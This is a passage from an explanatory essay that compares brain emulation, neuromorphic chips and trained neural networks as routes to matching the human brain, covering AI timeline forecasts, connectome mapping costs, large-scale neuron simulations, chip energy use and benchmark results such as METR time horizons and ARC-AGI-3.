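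12 / log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years, or 12 / log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years.

Counting from 2020, that is the difference between 2042 and 2032. Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030.

Cotra based her low rate mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. She lowered the rate further because a transformative model would be a harder target than a standard test. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Later research found that methods improve fastest on the hardest tasks, where there is more left to discover.

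Alexander is fairly generous to both sides. He notes that progress has mostly followed smooth trends in computation, as Cotra assumed, and that the new kind of method Yudkowsky expected had not appeared. But he thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, since either existing methods would succeed quickly or people would look for others. Yudkowsky deserves more credit than this for his Go example, which he used to challenge the assumed rate of improvement in methods. That assumption turned out to cause most of the error in Cotra's forecast.

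The verdict of "20 years too late" is also provisional. Nobody had yet built the kind of AI that Cotra was forecasting, so Alexander was comparing her date with newer forecasts. Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040 in 2022.

Alexander reports that the forecast hardly changes if you keep only the anchor based on a network with a horizon of hours or days and drop the rest, including evolution. The choice of anchors matters even less when growth is faster. A 1,000-fold error in the computation required moves the date by more than five years if growth is 3.6-fold a year, but by less than three years if it is 10.7-fold.

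## What has been built so far: simulated brains, brain-like chips and trained networks

People are trying three ways to build a machine that matches the brain. Some copy a brain in software, some design chips that work like neurons, and some train networks on examples without copying the brain. Brain-sized simulations are getting closer to the brain's speed but do very little. Brain-like chips aim to match its efficiency. Trained networks have come much closer than either to matching its ability.

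### Mapping a brain

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe how one would copy a brain:

1. Record as many neurons as possible while the animal is alive, and switch some of them on or off to see what changes.
2. Preserve the dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph them with an electron microscope.
3. Trace every neuron from slice to slice. Software does most of the tracing and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring map, or connectome, of the neurons and the synapses between them.
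4. Write a model in which each neuron follows an equation, and adjust the unknown quantities, such as the strengths of synapses, until the model matches the recordings.
5. Validate the model by checking its predictions against recordings held back from step 4, and by connecting it to a simulated or robotic body and comparing its behaviour with the animal's.

Like Rapaport, they call the result an emulation only if its internal workings are also like the original's. A language model trained on somebody's diary might write just like them. If you asked it about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make up an answer, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

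Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced that Google, the research institute HHMI Janelia and their partners had mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. The map has over 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, while a 2024 map of a female fly's brain has about 140,000. The Russian-language article *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (2026) reports that the male map has about 125 million synaptic connections and took around ten years, and that mapping even a brain this small requires a lot of checking by hand.

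Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest dense map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and that people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. A human sample of the same size, less than a millionth of a human brain, contains about 16,000 identified cells, of which people have fully checked 104.

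Brain mapping has become much cheaper. The original map of the roundworm *C. elegans* cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to map and a human brain $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of larval zebrafish. The price per neuron would have to fall about a thousandfold for a human map to cost what a mouse map would today. The images of a human brain would also fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes before compression.

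A wiring map doesn't show how the brain works, though. An electron microscope shows where a synapse is but reveals little about its receptors or about the channels in the cells on either side, which determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Recordings of neural activity could supply some of this information, but the most complete so far cover only about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain or half of a roundworm's neurons at once, usually too slowly to catch every spike. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recordings of mammals at this level of detail to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They would study small animals to learn how to infer what a neuron does from its structure, then apply that knowledge to larger brains.

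The roundworm is a reason to doubt that simulating a human brain will be quick. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring map in 1986. Four decades later, the best models reproduce only some of its behaviours, and computing power can't be the obstacle with so few neurons.

Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the report on emulation, and colleagues built a model of the whole adult brain from the female wiring map, using very simple neurons and setting the strength of each connection by its number of synapses. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which neurons respond to taste and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. So a wiring map can be enough to predict how some circuits behave, without detailed measurements of every synapse. However, feeding, like grooming, is a fairly fixed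 behaviour, and it is less clear that the same shortcut would work for what an animal has learned.

### Running as many neurons as a brain has

Computers can run networks much larger than anyone can map, because a program can use statistics to fill in unknown connections. In 2025 an American and Japanese team simulated a mouse's whole cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (University of Electro-Communications, 2025) describes the model, which has 86 connected regions and was built from databases of cell types and connections.

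Other groups have reached human scale with simpler neurons. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) used 14,012 graphics chips. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) used 32 graphics chips to run a much smaller model, made up of patches from 32 vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex.

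| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Model of each neuron | Computing time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | 32 seconds |
| Golosio and colleagues, macaque | 4.1 million | 24 billion | A single voltage | About 15 seconds |
| Lu and colleagues, human scale | 86 billion | 48 trillion | A single voltage | 65 seconds |
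| Feng and colleagues, human scale | 86 billion | 100 trillion | A single voltage | Not stated |

Golosio and colleagues also project that JUPITER, a European supercomputer, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Their largest actual runs used 1,024 chips to simulate about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. For bigger networks, they had four processes each build their share of the connections, as though the rest of the network existed, and measured the memory used. This is a sensible test of whether the network would fit in memory, but it didn't simulate any spikes.

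The human-scale run by Lu and colleagues was 65 times slower than real time with neurons firing seven times per second on average. Real neurons probably fire less often, and a quieter network would have fewer spikes to deliver, so the gap in speed could be smaller than it looks. The gap in energy is enormous. If each chip drew about 300 watts, a simulated second took

14,012 × 300 × 65 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁸ joules,

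or about 14 million times what a brain uses in a second.

The Fugaku simulation gives a rough check on the estimates of the brain's computing power. Feng and colleagues cite a speed of 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for it. At 32 seconds of computing per simulated second, each neuron took

(7.31 × 10¹⁵ × 32) / (9 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per simulated second,

and 86 billion such neurons would take about 2 × 10²¹. That is a little below Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10²² for a model that tracks ion channels. It is probably too high for a human brain, whose many small cerebellar neurons need fewer compartments.

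Arithmetic didn't limit either supercomputer. Fugaku can do 442 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the mouse cortex simulation used under 2% of that. The *CerebroSim* run reached 24.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 1% of its nodes' theoretical peak. Feng and colleagues explain that delivering spikes takes little calculation but a lot of searching through memory, because each neuron's targets are scattered. The messages are also tiny, averaging 357 bytes, while the network links reach full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes. Sending them one by one would use about 4% of the available bandwidth. *CerebroSim* groups messages that are going the same way, and sends some of them early because real nerve signals take time to arrive.

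### Why the neuron count is not enough

None of these simulated brains can see, speak or solve a problem. A newborn baby, a retired judge and a patient under deep anaesthesia all have roughly 86 billion neurons, so the number of neurons can't explain why only the judge can follow a legal argument. That ability depends on which neurons connect, how strongly, and what the network is doing at the time. Similarly, a language model has as many weights and runs at the same speed before training as after, but it produces gibberish at first because its weights are random numbers.

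The synapses in *CerebroSim* are closer to those of the untrained language model. Brain scans determine how many neurons go in each small block of tissue and how likely the blocks are to connect, but the program draws the strengths and delays of individual synapses at random. These values never change, so the network can't learn. The program saves memory by regenerating each synapse from the same random seed whenever it needs it. In a smaller test, storing the synapses instead took about three times as much memory. A version that learned would have to store them, because the seed couldn't reproduce the changes made by learning.

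Feng and colleagues say their work makes human-brain models practical for studying disorders such as epilepsy, but their evidence is thin. They show spikes from 5,638 neurons in a normal and an epileptic version of the model, and describe the epileptic one as less stable. This difference between two settings of a program is not a successful prediction about a patient. They also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and brain scans, which they consider a promising subject for research.

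The mouse model is much more detailed, but it has no plasticity either. Anton Arkhipov, who led the American side, told GeekWire that it also lacks neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond) and detailed sensory input. He thinks a model of a macaque's whole brain would fit on Fugaku, but warned that running a brain model doesn't make it "complete or accurate". Much of the missing information has to come from experiments, so a faster computer wouldn't supply it.

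Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard for brain emulation that includes an accurate wiring map, diverse cell types, neurons with compartments, and connections that grow, change and disappear. The human-scale simulations meet almost none of these requirements. They show that memory and the links between chips are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains, and that the lack of data is a more basic limit.

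Some researchers hope to avoid measuring every synapse by training a network to predict a brain's activity. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported on a plan to train a model of the human brain on data to be collected over five years. It noted that the model's feasibility and usefulness are still open questions. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reported that neuroscientists also disagree about whether models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work. By the standard of the diary example, a model could predict responses very well and still be only a simulation. That might be enough to test a drug, but it wouldn't preserve a particular person's memories unless the recordings happened to capture them.

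### How brain-like chips save energy

Ordinary computers use a lot of energy to move data between memory and processor. *Brain-inspired computing* (Mehonic and Kenyon, 2021) compares the brain's 20 watts with 7.9 megawatts for a digital simulation of about the same size, or about 400,000 times as much power. This probably understates the difference, because the 7.9-megawatt figure matches that of Sequoia, an IBM supercomputer that in 2012 ran a network with about 10¹⁴ synapses some 1,500 times slower than real time. If Sequoia is the source, the computer used about 600 million times as much energy as a brain for each simulated second.

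Neuromorphic chips use several methods to reduce this waste:

- They put a small memory beside each group of artificial neurons, so a synaptic weight travels a fraction of a millimetre instead of coming from a separate chip.
- They are event-driven, which means that a circuit works only when a spike arrives. If each neuron fires once per second and the chip runs in steps of a millisecond, only about one neuron in a thousand has anything to send at each step.
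- Some use analogue circuits. A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it before, so it can store a weight. When a voltage is applied, the current that flows is the voltage multiplied by the memristor's conductance, and currents that meet in one wire add up. A grid of memristors can therefore multiply and add without moving the weights at all.

Analogue circuits are often more efficient than digital ones. Jung, Kalcher and colleagues (2023) write in *Neuromorphic Computing* that they are also more accurate, but this is doubtful because analogue components are noisy and no two are exactly alike. Mehonic and Kenyon explain the advantage better. They argue that digital circuits use energy to achieve reliability, and that many AI tasks may not need such high reliability.

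The energy saved by event-driven chips also depends on the task. They skip the work for silent neurons, which saves a lot when most neurons are silent most of the time, as in the brain, but little when most are busy. Ordinary chips waste less energy when many users share them, so neuromorphic chips are most likely to beat them in devices that serve one user and wait for something to happen, such as sensors and small robots.

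### The largest brain-like machines

The largest neuromorphic machines are digital, so they use the first two methods but not the third. Intel's Hala Point, announced in April 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a machine about the size of a microwave oven. It has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel says it can run all its neurons 20 times faster than a brain does. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, announced in August 2025, has 960 Darwin 3 chips, with over 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses in total, and draws about 2,000 watts.

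SpiNNaker2, developed in Dresden and Manchester, is more flexible because it simulates neurons in software. Each chip has 152 small ordinary processors, and each processor simulates around 1,000 neurons. A machine in Dresden is designed to simulate about 5 billion neurons, and Leipzig University has ordered one that can simulate at least 650 million neurons. SpiNNcloud, the company that sells these machines, claims they are 18 times as energy-efficient as graphics chips, but that ratio will depend on the program.

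A count of neurons makes these machines look closer to the brain than they are. About 75 Hala Points would have as many neurons as a human brain and would draw 195 kilowatts. But Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron, and a brain has at least 1,000. To hold 10¹⁴ synapses you would need

10¹⁴ / (1.28 × 10¹¹) ≈ 780 machines,

which would draw up to 2 megawatts. Darwin Monkeys would need about the same, so by this measure both are still about 100,000 times less efficient than the brain. Hala Point's speed advantage doesn't help much, because a machine that runs 20 times too fast still has no room for the missing synapses.

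A machine's capacity can also be much larger than any simulation run on it. Engineers in Manchester built the first SpiNNaker machine, with a million processors, to simulate up to a billion neurons. In a 2019 demonstration, it simulated a realistic piece of cortex with 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses in real time. Zhejiang University says its Darwin Monkey machine has simulated the brains of several animals, including a macaque. A macaque's brain has about 6 billion neurons, about three times the machine's capacity, so that simulation must leave out most of them or group them together.

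Brain-like chips have so far been useful mostly for small or specialised tasks. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2. They estimated that it would produce text up to three times as fast as a comparable model on a small graphics chip, while using half the energy. Bradley Theilman and Aimone, both at Sandia National Laboratories, used Loihi 2 to solve the equations that engineers use to calculate how structures bend. Zhejiang University reports that Darwin Monkey has run a brain-inspired version of a DeepSeek model on reasoning and mathematics.

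A factor of two in energy is useful but tiny compared with the factor of 100,000. Nobody has used one of these machines to train a leading AI model or to show a broad human ability that ordinary chips lack. Hala Point has too few synapses to store the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3 at one weight per synapse.

Aimone warned in 2017 against measuring such machines by counting their neurons or synaptic operations. A FLOP is a useful unit because engineers know how it relates to both transistors and the calculations people want done. Nobody knows the equivalent unit for a brain, so counting synaptic operations is more like counting transistors. He still expected brain-like computing to keep improving, because better computers would help neuroscientists learn more about the brain, which would lead to better algorithms. Deep learning imitated the early visual system, and he thought algorithms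 based on memory and planning might follow.

Neuroscience has since collected the data Aimone hoped for, but it hasn't driven the main advances in AI. Language models got better mostly through more data, more computation and new training methods. Aimone's idea may still prove right, but brain-like chips don't yet have an algorithm that needs them, which is what would make them most valuable.

### Training without copying

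To train a network, engineers choose its layout, a large set of examples and a way of measuring errors, and then run gradient descent. Another company with enough chips and data can follow the same procedure and get a similar result. The procedure produces a list of billions or trillions of numbers that nobody wrote or can read as an explanation of how the network works.

The inventors of turbo codes also lacked a proof for their method, but they could at least measure it against Shannon's limit. AI companies can predict fairly well how a network's average error will fall as they add computation, but they have no theory for predicting which abilities it will have at a given error. They have to train it and test it, so almost everything we know about what these systems can do comes from tests, and each test covers only some of what people do.

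METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task they can handle. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the agent's "50% time horizon". In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025, though METR later corrected recent values downwards by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and said that its tasks can't measure longer horizons reliably.

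This is a huge improvement, but a horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that an agent can replace somebody for two working days. It fails half the tasks of that length, and it succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks several times shorter. The tasks are also self-contained, and a program can score the results. The people METR timed were new to the project, and someone who knew it well might be much quicker.

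ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can cope with something unfamiliar. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, and a system's score depends partly on how few moves it needs compared with a person. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the program that passes the game to the model and returns its moves (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

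Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The standard score is the right one for comparing models. The higher score is still relevant to whether computers can match human ability, because it doesn't matter whether a skill comes from the weights or from the software around them, just as a person may use a notebook. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that either result makes Astra a general intelligence, and short games with hidden rules are a narrow sample of what people learn to do.

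Research is a harder test because nobody can write down the right answer beforehand. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers went similarly. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and stronger models have appeared since. Researchers also reject a lot of work done by people. But the result suggests that an agent may be able to carry out experiments without being able to judge which ones are worth doing, and tests with automatic scoring mainly measure the first ability.

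### Is this equal ability?

If equal ability means performing particular tasks that people perform, trained networks already have it in many cases. In 2020, machines were far from being able to solve a complex software problem within an hour, one of Carlsmith's examples, but METR's results suggest that agents can now often do it. A supporter of this view can add that nearly every list of things machines couldn't do has got shorter, and that it would be odd to expect a machine to succeed at everything when no person can.

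If matching the brain means performing the whole range of human tasks, today's machines do not match it. They are much weaker than people at physical work in unfamiliar places, and the study by Kirgis and colleagues gives a reason to doubt their research judgement. A person who joins a company gets better at the job for years, while most AI systems keep the same weights after release and rely on notes and the text in their current context. The brain simulations whose synapses never change have the same weakness.

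The second meaning is closer to what most people expect from a machine that matches the brain, so "equal ability" still seems too strong. But an agent that builds working software or figures out the rules of a new game has done the task, however it works inside, so the tests no longer support the claim that trained networks can only imitate human work superficially.

Trained networks do surprisingly well on power too. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a server with eight H800 chips produced about 14,800 tokens per second for all its users together. The chips draw up to 5,600 watts, or 0.4 joules per token. At five tokens per second, a little faster than people talk, one user's share is about 2 watts, or perhaps 4 with cooling and the rest of the server. The arithmetic comes to about

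5 × 2 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) = 3.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s,

less than a thousandth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

For ordinary conversation, a computer can already use less power than a brain, without matching most estimates of the brain's speed. However, the low figure depends on many people sharing the server, and current models may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which uses more energy. A brain also does much more than produce text, so this comparison doesn't show that computers are as efficient in general.

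| Route | Speed | Power | Ability shown | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the brain | Human-scale network of simple neurons, 65 times slower than real time | Megawatts | Predicts some feeding and grooming circuits in flies, but no human mental task | The strengths of real synapses, how they change, and which biological details matter |
| Brain-like chips | 1 to 2 billion neurons, on Hala Point up to 20 times faster than real time | 2 to 2.6 kilowatts, or about 2 megawatts for 10¹⁴ synapses | Small language models, engineering equations and other specialised tasks | Which algorithms would make good use of them |
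| Trained networks | About 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s for one conversation | A few watts per conversation on a shared server | Many software tasks and unfamiliar games, with weaker results in research and physical work | Why training produces particular abilities, and how to keep learning after release |
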